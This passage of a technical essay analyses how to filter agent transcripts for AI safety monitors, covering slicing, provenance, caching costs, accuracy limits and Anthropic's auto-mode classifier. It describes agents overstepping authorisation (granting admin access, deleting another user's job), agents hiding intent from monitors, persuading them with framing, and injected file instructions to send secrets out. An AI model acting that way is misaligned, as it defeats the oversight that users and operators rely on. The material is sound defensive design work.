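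A user's message can't establish everything the monitor has to judge. Suppose the user writes, "The backup has finished, so go ahead and delete." Only the user can consent to the deletion, but whether the backup has finished is a fact about the disk. *PolicyGuide* (2026) lets users establish their own choices and preferences, but counts a policy condition as met only when a tool result confirms it. A filter for a policy that requires both consent and a finished backup would have to keep the user's message and the output of the backup program.

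The view must also show the limits of each approval. When a user of OpenAI's coding agent overrides a denial, the approval covers that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer still checks the retry. If the view showed only that the user had approved a deletion, the monitor couldn't tell which deletion, or whether the agent had already used the approval. Later messages matter too, because a user can withdraw permission partway through a session.

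Step 2 could become relevant again here. The path `/srv/releases` happens to contain the word the user put off limits. If the directory had been called `/srv/data2`, the monitor would have needed other evidence of what "build output" referred to, and the setting's value at the time of the request would be good evidence. The filter would then have to show steps 2 and 3 together and in order, so that the monitor didn't treat the old value as the current one.

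### Where did the arguments come from?

*ToolFence* (2026) tags each argument of a proposed call as coming from the user, from a named tool or from the model itself. A value from the user strongly supports the call, while a value from a tool supports it only if the user asked the agent to get the value from that tool.

The command `./clean.sh` has no arguments to tag. `BUILD_DIR` acts as an argument, but the script gets it through a file, so a filter that looked only at the command line would have nothing to trace. Tracing the value through the file leads back to the agent's own edit at step 3. The slice already contains that step, so answering the origin question adds no tokens in this case. If the agent had picked a directory from a listing and typed it into the command, the filter would have had to keep the listing, or at least the matching line. Anthropic's monitor receives no tool results,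 which rules out this kind of tracing but provides other protection.

A filter should also trace a value past its most recent source. Suppose the agent had read `build.env` again at step 38. A filter that used only that reading would tag `/srv/releases` as coming from a tool, although the agent had written the value itself. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) has a rule, No-History-Promotion, to stop a value from gaining authority only by passing through the agent's history.

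Some evidence suggests that asking these questions separately helps a monitor. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) built a monitor that checks the choice of tool, the source of its arguments and the interpretation of the request in separate stages. They tested it with 11 language models on 148 runs in which the agent had acted wrongly, mostly after an incomplete request. A single prompt asking whether the action was misaligned missed 44.3% of these runs. A single prompt that listed the provenance questions missed 14.7%, and the staged version missed 2.1%. On 62 wrong runs from another collection, the gains were smaller, with miss rates of 32.4%, 20.9% and 18.7% in the same order.

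The staged version raised false alarms from 10.9% to 14.5% on 34 harmless runs, but 34 runs are too few to tell whether the increase is real. The monitor also exempts free-form arguments, such as drafted text or code, because they have no single source to trace. The runs averaged about two steps, so the study supports asking separate questions but provides very little evidence about choosing text from a long transcript.

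### Why did the agent do it?

None of the three questions concerns the agent's decision itself, and for that decision the analogy with programs breaks down. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe models and tools as functions. Slightly simplified, one round of an agent's work is

$$a = M(h), \qquad (d', r) = f(d, a)$$

The model $M$ reads the history $h$ and produces a call $a$. The tool $f$ takes that call and a datastore $d$, which stands for the files and other state that tools share. It returns a changed datastore $d'$ and a result $r$.

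The history isn't an input to $f$, so a monitor that has the call $a$ can work out the change to the datastore without information about how the model arrived at the call. Earlier steps influence the effect only through what they left in $d$, which is why 620 tokens can be enough. To explain why the model made the call, a filter would have to keep everything in $h$ that could have changed the model's output.

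A line of ordinary code uses a few named variables, but a language model conditions on its whole context. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), when a model reads data from several sources, a tracker can currently only assume that the output depends on all of them. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the step that made an agent fail, models each step as dependent on every earlier one, although its software logs narrower links. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in slicing programs that call language models. Without information about how the model uses its prompt, a slicer has to keep all the code that feeds the prompt.

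One could try to identify which parts of the history the model used. *AGORA* (2026) deletes one past step and checks whether the agent's next action changes. In its example, an agent is about to cool a metal block. Deleting the record of picking up the block makes the agent look at the block instead, but deleting an earlier look at a thermometer changes nothing. The test fails when the history contains the same information twice, because deleting either copy leaves the other. This is likely to be common, since agents often reread files.

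*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead measures attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text a model reads. The paper proves that a passage with no attention from later positions has, to a first approximation, no influence on the output. But every passage gets some attention weight, and a tiny weight doesn't rule out influence. In one of the paper's constructions, changing a passage with a weight of about two billionths flips the output, because the new content attracts nearly all the attention. Similarly, the setting `MODE` in the deletion program mattered because of an assignment that never ran.

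Xu and colleagues therefore settle for a statistical guarantee. They tested prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, and 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the model's output. When they set their tool to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it identified 44–66% of the unused ones, so a filter could drop roughly 5–9% of all inputs. The prompts averaged fewer than two inputs each, and a long transcript probably contains more that the model ignored. Still, a sound slice for "why did the agent do this?" has to include nearly the whole transcript, while a slice for "what will this command change?" can be small.

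Designers can recover some of the missing structure by having the agent write a plan first. In *SPA* (2026), plans have explicit branches and loops, and every step inside a branch inherits the security labels of the data used to choose the branch. This makes the plan's control dependences visible, but the model's reasons for writing the plan are as hard to slice as before.

### When the danger lies in the reason

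An agent might delete old logs to free disk space, or because they record its own mistake. The command, the files and the user's general permission to tidy up could be identical in both cases. If a view is built to judge only effect and authorisation, and leaves out the agent's reasons, the monitor might have no way to tell the two apart.

Sometimes a better effect criterion is enough. For example, destroying the only record of what an agent did is harmful whatever the motive, so the designer can add that record to the list of things to protect. For other cases, a separate monitor can judge the agent's reasons from a fuller record that includes its written reasoning. Anthropic treats the two monitors as complementary. An agent that hides its aim may still propose an action that breaks a rule, and an agent whose actions look harmless may reveal its aim in its reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues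 warn that OpenAI's reviewer doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent, and call for other checks, including monitoring the model's written reasoning.

The monitor that judges an agent's reasons doesn't have to delay every action. When security software at OpenAI flags unusual activity by the coding agent, another agent examines the original request, the tool calls and their results, and the approval decisions. It passes its analysis to the security team, who have to distinguish expected behavior and honest mistakes from events that need escalation. It makes sense to use the full transcript in this kind of review.

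Written reasoning is also weaker evidence than a record of what a command did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* treats a stated rationale as a self-report, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on one it never mentions. Splitting the work between two monitors leaves a gap if an agent's purpose shows in neither its actions nor its reasoning, and giving the action monitor a longer history wouldn't close it.

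### Harm that no single action shows

Suppose an agent may refund customers up to $50 at a time and $1,000 a day in total. It proposes forty refunds of $45 each. A monitor that judges every refund on its own will approve all forty, and the agent will pay out $1,800. The criterion has to be a running total,

$$T_k = T_{k-1} + x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the amount of the proposed refund and $T_{k-1}$ is the total so far. A slice on $T_k$ contains every earlier refund that day, so it grows with each payment, and a filter that kept only recent steps would give the monitor too low a total. The harness can avoid both problems by storing $T_{k-1}$ and showing the monitor that one number. The monitor would then stop the 23rd refund, which would take the total from $990 to $1,035.

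The harness has to decide when a payment counts toward the spending limit. As *ToolFence* notes, the record of a call doesn't prove that the operation succeeded. But if the harness waits for confirmation before adding an amount, several pending payments could all pass against the same outdated total. It is safer to add the amount on approval and subtract it only after a confirmed failure. The harness should also keep one total per account, because two agents that share an account but have separate totals could together spend twice the limit.

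Coding agents already use running counts to decide when their monitor has refused too often. OpenAI's agent stops after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews of the same turn. Anthropic's goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A count over the last fifty reviews is enough to detect when an agent is stuck, but it leaves out older events, whereas a spending total must cover the whole period its limit applies to.

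A monitor can detect many multi-step harms without keeping a total. In the `clean.sh` case, the script and the current value of `BUILD_DIR` were enough to reveal the danger. The monitor needs a total when each action adds a little to the harm, as with spending or the release of personal details that together identify someone.

### Writing the criterion down

A designer can write the criterion for each type of action in six steps:

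1. Name the losses the monitor should prevent, as changes to particular things. "Deletes files outside the build directory" is usable, while "does something destructive" isn't.
2. Choose the point at which to judge those changes. If the agent joins several commands into one line, that point is the end of the line. Anthropic's monitor treats such a chain as a single action.
3. List everything the action will read, including scripts, settings and links to other folders, and note where the harness can get each current value. If it can't get one, the view should mark the value as unknown so that the monitor doesn't rely on an old one.
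4. List the user messages and standing permissions that could allow or forbid the action, along with any single-use approvals and whether the agent has used them.
5. Decide which arguments need a known origin, and trace each one through any intermediate files to the user, a tool or the agent.
6. For harm that adds up, specify the quantity, the account it belongs to, the period and the limit.

For `clean.sh`, the third step would have found the script's text. If the harness can't supply an item like that in time, the monitor should pass the action to a person.

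## What transcript length costs in money, delay and accuracy

Dropping text is risky, so the designer needs to know the benefits of showing the monitor less. The money saved depends mostly on how the model's provider charges for text it has already processed, and the saving can be surprisingly small on short sessions. A shorter view can make the monitor more or less accurate.

### Forty reviews of one transcript

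Suppose a transcript grows evenly to 60,000 tokens over 40 steps, and the monitor reviews every step. Each step adds 1,500 tokens. If the monitor rereads the whole transcript each time, it reads 1,500 tokens at the first review, 3,000 at the second and 60,000 at the last, which comes to

$$1{,}500 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40) = 1{,}230{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

Only 60,000 of these are new. The other 1,170,000 repeat text from earlier reviews.

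Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated work. A language model computes intermediate values for every token in a prompt, and the provider can store these values and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for the repeated text, the forty reviews cost as much as 60,000 + 117,000 = 177,000 full-price tokens. Caching therefore removes 86% of the original cost before any filter runs. Forty separate views of 2,000 tokens each would cost as much as 80,000 full-price tokens.

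### The same sum at current prices

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists even larger discounts for its newest large models. Rereading cached text costs a fortieth of the normal input price on Claude Fable 5.2 and a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5. Storing the text costs extra: 1.25 times the normal price for a cache that lasts five minutes, or twice the normal price for one that lasts an hour. With $n$ reviews and a final length of $L$, the cost in full-price tokens is

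$$C = wL + rL\,\frac{n-1}{2}$$

where $w$ is the price of writing to the cache and $r$ the price of reading from it, both as multiples of the normal input price. For Fable 5.2 and the five-minute cache, this gives 75,000 + 29,250 = 104,250 tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the equivalent prices for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as of October 2026.

| Model | Whole transcript, no cache | Whole transcript, cached | Forty 2,000-token views |
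|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9.84 | $0.83 | $0.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.92 | $0.53 | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.30 | $1.92 | $0.80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.46 | $0.27 | $0.16 |

On Fable 5.2, the filter saves 19 cents over the whole session. If its views averaged more than about 2,600 tokens, it would save nothing. On GPT-6 Astra, where cached text still costs a tenth of the normal price, the break-even average is 4,800 tokens.

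Filtering also costs money. A filter that runs as ordinary code, such as a walk through a dependence graph, costs almost nothing per review, but one that uses a language model has to read the transcript to shorten it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that costs $0.10 per million input tokens, could reread the cached transcript at all forty steps for about two cents. If Fable 5.2 did both the filtering and the judging, the total would be $1.47, which is more than it would cost to show the monitor everything.

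Two costs that appear in neither column can easily exceed the difference between the columns. The first is for reading the monitor's instructions. If they take up 3,000 tokens, forty uncached readings on Fable 5.2 would cost $0.96. Putting them first in every prompt lets the provider cache them, which reduces the cost to about five cents. Putting the view before the instructions loses more than the filter saved. The second cost is for the monitor's own writing, at $40 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning for each verdict adds $0.80, nearly as much as all the monitor's cached reading.

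### When a filter breaks the cache

Filtering can also raise the cost. Suppose a designer removes only half of the transcript and chooses which half again for every proposed action. If the resulting views differ from near the start, the provider can reuse almost nothing from its cache, and the monitor reads 615,000 tokens at full price. On Fable 5.2 that costs $4.92, nearly six times as much as showing the monitor the whole transcript with caching.

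*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict for agents that summarise or prune their old tool calls to save space. Changing early text forces the provider to reprocess everything after it. The experiments measured how much caching saves on web research tasks, with 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching method. The best method for each model cut costs by 41–80%. Most of that saving came from a fixed 10,000-token block of instructions, but most of what a monitor reads is the transcript.

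A filter can preserve the cache by deciding whether to keep each step when it arrives and never changing that decision. Each view then begins with the previous view. If such a filter kept half of the text, the forty reviews would cost $0.42 on Fable 5.2. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent filters this way by dropping every tool result.

A slice can't work this way, because it works backwards from the proposed action. When the agent edited `build.env` at step 3, nothing yet showed that a deletion at step 41 would depend on the edit. A filter that had to decide at step 3 would have to keep every change to a setting. One compromise is to put text that every view needs, such as the monitor's instructions and the user's messages, at the front in a fixed order, and add the steps selected for the current action at the end. The provider can then cache the front part if it is long enough. According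 to Lumer and colleagues, the minimum in January 2026 was 1,024 tokens on the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested and 4,096 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Long sessions and rare reviews

The forty-step session flatters caching because it is short. The cost of rereading grows with the square of the number of steps, while the cost of fixed-size views grows only in proportion to it. If each step adds $t$ tokens, filtering is cheaper when the average view is shorter than

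$$t\left(w + r\,\frac{n-1}{2}\right).$$

At 1,500 tokens per step on Fable 5.2, the break-even length, above which a filtered view costs more than the cached full transcript, rises from 2,600 tokens for 40 steps to about 9,400 for 400 steps. A 400-step session ends with a transcript of 600,000 tokens. Reading the full transcript so far at every step costs about $30 even with caching, compared with $6.40 for 400 filtered views of 2,000 tokens each.

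Some providers also charge more per token for long prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, input and cached text cost twice as much for the whole request if it exceeds 272,000 input tokens. The monitor would cross that threshold at step 182, and the 400 reviews would cost about $227, compared with $8 for the filtered views. Haiku 5.5, the cheap model from the earlier calculation, costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so using it to select text at each of the 400 steps would cost about $6.20. That would nearly double the cost of the filtered design on Fable 5.2, but the total would still be well below $30.

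Long gaps between reviews also raise the cost, because the cache expires. If the agent runs a slow test suite just before the 30th review and the five-minute cache lapses, the monitor has to cache 43,500 old tokens again. That adds about $0.43 on Fable 5.2, which raises the cost of the entire cached session by about half. Using the one-hour cache throughout would have added $0.36.

Many deployments review only a few actions, such as the 720 out of 10,000 in OpenAI's snapshot. Suppose the monitor reviews an action when the transcript reaches 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the cache expires between reviews. Reading the full transcript each time then costs $0.96 on Fable 5.2, while reading three short views costs $0.05. Filtering saves the largest share of the cost in this case, though the total is small.

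### Delay

Longer prompts also make the agent wait longer for a verdict. Lumer and colleagues measured the time until a model produced its first token. With a 50,000-token prompt, caching cut this time from 4.29 to 1.70 seconds for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In their main test, with 10,000 tokens of instructions, the best caching method for each model cut it by 6% to 31%. Caching the whole conversation made GPT-4o 8.8% slower than no caching, probably because storing new tool results took extra time. These timings vary with server load, so a designer should measure the delay on the service the monitor will use.

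The monitor can read a short view faster, but it can't start until the filter has finished. If the filter calls a language model, the agent waits for two models in a row. But the filter can do much of its work earlier. While the agent is working, the harness can record which files each command changed. When the agent proposes an action, the harness then only needs to look up the relevant steps.

A designer can also pay for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast, at twice the normal price. *Pricing* specifies that the gain is in output tokens per second, so fast mode helps a monitor that writes out long reasoning more than one that reads a long transcript and answers in a word.

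### No filter can add information

Money and delay would matter less if filtering reliably improved the monitor's judgment. There is a mathematical limit on how far it can do so. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of the text a monitor receives when the proposed action is harmless, and $P_1$ the distribution when it is dangerous. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \max_A \,[P_0(A) - P_1(A)],$$

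where $A$ ranges over all sets of possible texts. It is 0 if both kinds of action produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text ever occurs with both.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the harmless actions that the monitor approves and the dangerous ones that it blocks. Blocking everything, approving everything and tossing a coin all score 50%. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a classical result to bound what any monitor can achieve. If $A$ is the set of texts that monitor $M$ approves, then

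$$\mathrm{BA}(M) = \tfrac12\,[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,[P_0(A) - P_1(A)] \le \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)}{2}.$$

An ideal monitor reaches the bound by approving exactly those texts that are more likely to come with a harmless action.

A filter can't raise the total variation distance. Any set of filtered views corresponds to the set of transcripts that the filter turns into those views, so any separation the views allow was already available in the transcripts. This holds even if the filter makes random choices, as long as it works from the transcript alone. A filter that fetches `clean.sh` from the disk adds new information, so its views can allow more separation than the transcript does.

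Suppose a designer tests a monitor on many versions of the `clean.sh` session. Step 3 changes `BUILD_DIR` to `/srv/releases` in half of them and to a harmless scratch directory in the other half. Everything else follows the same distribution in both halves. If the monitor sees the script and step 3, the distance is 1 and a perfect score is possible. If the filter drops only step 3, the distance is 0 and no monitor can score above 50%, regardless of its capability or reasoning time.

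In an intermediate case, a test log might happen to print the releases path in 30% of the dangerous sessions and none of the harmless ones. The distance without step 3 is then 0.3, and the best score is 65%. A monitor could reach that score by blocking whenever the path appears, but it would miss 70% of the dangerous deletions.

### Why a limited reader may do better with less

The bound describes an ideal monitor, and real monitors fall short of it. Xu divides the shortfall into three parts. Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of monitors with the same limits on what they know, and let $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$ be the greatest separation that any monitor in the class can achieve. Then

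$$1 - \mathrm{BA}(M) = \underbrace{\tfrac12(1 - \mathrm{TV})}_{\text{missing from the text}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(\mathrm{TV} - \mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{missing knowledge}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(1 + \mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}) - \mathrm{BA}(M)}_{\text{poor use of both}}.$$

A filter that only removes text can't supply missing information, but it may help the monitor make better use of what is left. Suppose a monitor scores 80% on full transcripts that contain everything it needs. A filter then removes the decisive step from 10% of the dangerous sessions, so they look just like harmless ones. This adds 5 points of error. If the shorter transcripts also cut the monitor's other errors from 20 points to 8, its score rises to 87%. The average improves, but the monitor can no longer recognise the danger in a tenth of the dangerous sessions.

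The accuracy case for filtering depends on how much harm the extra text does. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to isolate the effect of length. They split short problems into the evidence needed to solve them and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation from the original as a failure.

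Models could often recite the evidence and still fail to use it. On one task, the model saw the values of 50 variables and had to add up three of them. Adding 30,000 tokens of essays reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy on the sums from 68% to 2%, though it still recited the text correctly 99% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when essays were added, though it recited the text correctly 97% of the time with or without them.

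The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues repeated the test with spaces in their place. They then tried blocking the model's attention to the filler altogether, and, separately, moving the evidence next to the question with all the spaces in front. These are the losses for Llama with 30,000 tokens of filler, in percentage points:

| Filler | Adding three variables | Multiple choice |
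|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 24.2 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | 48.0 | 20.2 |
| Filler that the model cannot attend to | 50.0 | 21.1 |
| Spaces before the evidence | 20.0 | 19.4 |

Distraction and distance clearly account for some of the loss on the sums, but a good part of it remains without them. These results come from small models, however. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school maths problems and at most about 3 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the maths. The paper prints identical Claude figures for two tasks, probably by mistake, so the Claude results are hard to interpret.

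Du and colleagues also tried a remedy similar to a filter, in which the model copied out the relevant text and then solved the problem from a new prompt containing only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a harder test that required finding the relevant documents among many others. The remedy fails if the copy is incomplete. Du and colleagues left the smaller models out of the harder test because they failed to find the right text and so scored below the baseline. Even GPT-4o had the question to tell it what to look for, which a monitor's filter often lacks.

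Newer models still have trouble with longer transcripts. When GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 monitored coding agents, they missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless work as in the original transcripts. They did worst when the action was in the middle of the transcript. More reasoning usually helped, and so did reminders throughout the text to look for harmful actions, at least when the actions were obvious. A strong current monitor probably handles 60,000 tokens much better than the small models in Du and colleagues' experiment handled 30,000, so filtering the `clean.sh` transcript may improve accuracy only slightly. The 600,000-token session is a better candidate for filtering, for both cost and accuracy.

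### Length affects some monitors and not others

Xu tested how monitors behave when the text contains no clue. A customer asks an online service for a stored personal detail, and the monitor has to decide whether the answer came from another customer's record. Xu drew both customers' values from the same small pool and assigned them by coin flip, so the distance between clean and leaking sessions was exactly 0. Seven models judged agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with the detail stated halfway through. Their average balanced accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. The theorem requires this result, which means that adding more transcript can't make up for a missing fact.

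The same models also received the missing information (a second run with the other customer's data changed) and a rule for comparing the two answers. They averaged 90.0% on single-turn sessions and 86.3% at 16 turns, but the average obscures large differences between models. From 2 to 64 turns, five of the seven models stayed level or improved by up to 9 points, while Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 points. Both had been nearly perfect on short sessions, so their scores there did not predict the drop. A designer therefore can't use another model's results, or the monitor's own results on short transcripts, to tell whether a monitor needs shorter views.

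Language models can miss a problem even in very short text. In another of Xu's tests, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The distance was 1, and a 20-line program scored 100%, but nine language models averaged 60.9% on an exchange only two lines long. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, the average among the seven models that took both versions rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same instruction made no difference when the distance was 0. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current monitors may need less prompting. Still, a designer whose monitor performs poorly on full transcripts should first try telling it exactly what to check, because an extra sentence adds very little text and can't remove the step that matters.

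## Keeping only some kinds of message

The simplest filter drops whole categories of text. The harness labels every entry in a transcript as coming from the user, the agent or a tool, so a few lines of ordinary code can keep some labels and discard the rest. This takes almost no compute, and because the filter decides what to keep from each step only once, when the step arrives, the provider's cache keeps working. But a label shows only who produced a piece of text, and a later action can depend on text from any of the three sources.

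Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor with this kind of filter. In auto mode, the monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews commands that the user would otherwise have to approve one at a time. Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of approval requests, and it built auto mode because people who approve requests that often stop paying attention to them.

### Which actions the monitor reviews

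In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, most actions never reach the monitor. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project directory and any command that matches a standing permission the user has set. The monitor reviews everything else: shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and the launch of subagents, which are additional agents that take over part of a task.

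Standing permissions could easily have left that last group empty. To avoid constant prompts, many users had allowed every shell command, or every command that starts Python. Auto mode suspends these broad permissions because they would let the most damaging commands skip the monitor, but it leaves narrow ones in force. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow permission can still let through a destructive argument, such as a script path the user didn't anticipate. An optional setting suspends the narrow permissions too, but this delays each command. If the user in the `clean.sh` case had once given `./clean.sh` a standing permission, the monitor would never have received step 41.

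The monitor can still see an edit that wasn't reviewed. The change to `build.env` at step 3 may run unreviewed, but it remains in the transcript as a tool call, so the monitor can read it when reviewing a later command.

### One view, read twice

The monitor works in two stages. The first writes a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the token is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the second stage reads the same prompt with a different final instruction, which tells it to reason carefully before deciding. Since only the ending differs, the second stage takes nearly all of its input from the cache. Both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its results.

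Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The filter removes what the agent writes to the user, the descriptions it attaches to its calls, and all tool results. The remaining record shows what the user asked for and what the agent tried to do, which is often enough to judge the action. Anthropic gives an example from its own staff in which the request and the command together reveal a mismatch. The user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control.

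The second stage can correct a hasty judgment by the first, but it can't recover a fact that the filter removed, because both stages receive the same filtered input.

### Why the agent's prose and the tool results go

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision. An agent might write that the user implicitly approved an action earlier, or that what it is about to delete is definitely its own. It can also mislead the monitor without lying. In the `clean.sh` case, the agent would probably have written sincerely that it was deleting the old build output as requested, and a monitor that trusted this sentence would have approved the command.

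The filter removes tool results for a different reason. They are the main way hostile text enters a transcript, since an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent later reads. Anthropic also argues that the monitor rarely needs them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send `.env`, which usually holds passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The monitor never sees that instruction, but sending secrets to an outside address goes against the user's wishes whatever prompted it. The argument is weaker when whether a command is appropriate depends on the tool result that came before it.

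Anthropic compared this view with two others. Adding back the agent's messages and the tool results made the monitor perform worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic suspects the shorter transcript works better because it is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. Showing only the tool calls gave the fewest misses of the three views, but the monitor then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

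The comparison is useful, but it shows little about tool results. Anthropic published no figures for the two alternatives, so the size of the drop is unknown. The longer view restored tool results and agent prose together, so the published material doesn't show whether a view with tool results but no agent prose would have beaten both views. The test cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The fault in these cases was that the agent had exceeded its instructions, and the natural evidence for that is the user's words and the agent's commands. A different view could easily have done best on a test set of actions that turned dangerous because of a file's contents.

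### Results, and where the misses came from

Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the user's environment, many of them disguised.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
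| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the calls the first has flagged, so these figures also show how well it tells harmless calls from the rest. It cleared about 95% of the harmless calls, but also about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the synthetic attempts that the first stage had caught. The 6.6% is presumably an average over repeated runs, since 6.6% of 52 cases is 3.4, which isn't a whole number.

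The monitor misses 17% of overeager actions, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number." The monitor is a large improvement for someone who had been running the agent with no checks, but switching to auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who read every command carefully before approving it.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were the consent errors described earlier. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action before, and the monitor treated that as permission for the next one. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

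This fits the result for tool calls alone. User messages keep the false alarm rate low because they let the monitor recognise real consent, but they probably also cause many of the misses, because the monitor can mistake other messages for consent. Without user messages, it misses less but raises more false alarms.

The filter may contribute to some errors about consent. Suppose the agent asks whether it should also delete three old branches from the server, and the user replies "yes". The filter keeps the reply but drops the question, so the monitor can't tell what the user approved. It can then either ignore a real permission or apply it to the wrong action. *Choose a permission mode*, in Anthropic's current documentation, sets a rule that suits a monitor with this limited view. To clear a block, a user must say which action is allowed and include the risky detail, such as which branch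 a force-push may overwrite. Permission to force-push isn't enough if it doesn't name the branch. Users have to write more under this rule, but the filter keeps what they write. An approval also covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing one.

Anthropic has since added sending code or secrets outside the user's environment to its list of hard denials, which no message from the user can override. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The monitor still has to recognise the leak, but it can no longer allow one by mistaking a request for consent.

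### How the rule compares with a slice

The earlier description of tools as functions helps explain why this rule works as well as it does. Each call turns the current state of the files and services into a new one. If the tools behave predictably and nobody else changes the files, anyone who knew the session's initial state, $d_0$, and all the calls could work out the current state without reading any results. Tool calls are therefore the right category to keep for judging what an action will do.

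But the monitor doesn't have $d_0$. The transcript shows parts of it only in tool results, such as when the agent opens a file that existed before the session. If a filter drops those results, the monitor sees every change the agent made but very little of what was there before.

At step 41 of the `clean.sh` case, the rule treats the available text as follows:

| Text | In the monitor's view? |
|---|---|
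| The user's request, with the exception for releases | Yes |
| Step 2, the old value of `BUILD_DIR` | No, because it is a tool result |
| Step 3, the edit that sets `/srv/releases` | Yes |
| Steps 4–39, the test runs | Commands only, without the logs |
| Step 40, the check for a lock file | Command only, without the answer |
| The contents of `clean.sh` | No, because they were never in the transcript |

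If the test commands average 20 tokens each, the view is about 1,000 tokens out of 60,000. It keeps the decisive edit and drops the outdated value that could have misled the monitor. The monitor still has to guess that `clean.sh` uses `BUILD_DIR`, but so would a reader of the full transcript. The filter has removed nothing that would help the monitor work out which directory the script will delete.

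The monitor could have read the same `clean.sh` if the agent had written it during the session, because the script's text would then have been part of a tool call. Anthropic instructs the monitor to judge a file that the agent writes and then runs by its contents, whatever its name suggests.

The rule is unsound because it drops the results of checks, so the monitor can see that the agent looked for a lock file but not whether it found one. The monitor would see the same messages if the agent found a lock and went ahead anyway as it would if there were no lock. A test run may also have changed a setting without the command showing it. The rule also keeps too much, since all 36 test commands stay whether or not they could affect the deletion. Unlike a slicer, it keeps the same kinds of message whichever action the monitor is reviewing.

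Anthropic acknowledges the loss of provenance. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", for example, the monitor can't tell whether the agent got the name from a query or made it up. In a related case from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent listed the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. That job might have belonged to someone else. If the listing had shown a single job under the user's own name, the deletion would have been fine, but the monitor would have seen the same request and the same commands, so no monitor with only that view could tell the two sessions apart.

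Without seeing the origin, the monitor can still err on the side of blocking. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it should block both deletions. This causes a false alarm in the harmless case, which Anthropic accepts in order to keep hostile text away from the monitor.

A similar gap affects one of the monitor's exceptions. By default, Anthropic lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session. But a cluster often assigns a job's name only after the agent submits it, and the name then appears in a tool result, which the filter drops. The harness lets users install a hook, a small program that runs after a tool call and can attach a note that is passed to the monitor. After each submission, a hook could record that the cluster created job abc123 for this session. The monitor would then receive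 that fact without the rest of the tool result.

### When another agent takes over

A filter that selects messages by type depends on correct labels, but when the main agent delegates a task to a subagent, its instruction appears in the subagent's transcript as a user message. A monitor that reads user messages to learn what the user wants would then read the main agent's instruction instead. Anthropic says such tasks "look fully authorized".

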